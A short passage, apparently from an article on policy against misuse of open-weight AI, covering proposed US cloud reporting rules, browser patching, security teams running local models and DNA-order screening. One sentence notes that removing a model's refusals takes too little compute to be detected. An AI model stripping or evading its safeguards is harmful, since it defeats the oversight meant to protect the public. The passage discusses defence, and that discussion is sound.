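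Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs, but the rules never took effect. The training reports would not have revealed someone who only ran a finished model, and removing refusals takes far too little computing to be noticed.

Potential targets can improve their defences without cooperation from Z.AI, Hugging Face or a cloud company. Once a browser flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it, whether they use an open-weight model, a stolen closed model or no AI at all. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Boudier advised security teams in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) to set up an open model on their own machines before they needed it.

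Slow repairs limit what this can achieve. In biology, companies that supply DNA can also screen orders, whatever model the customer used, though even improved screening software misses some dangerous designs.
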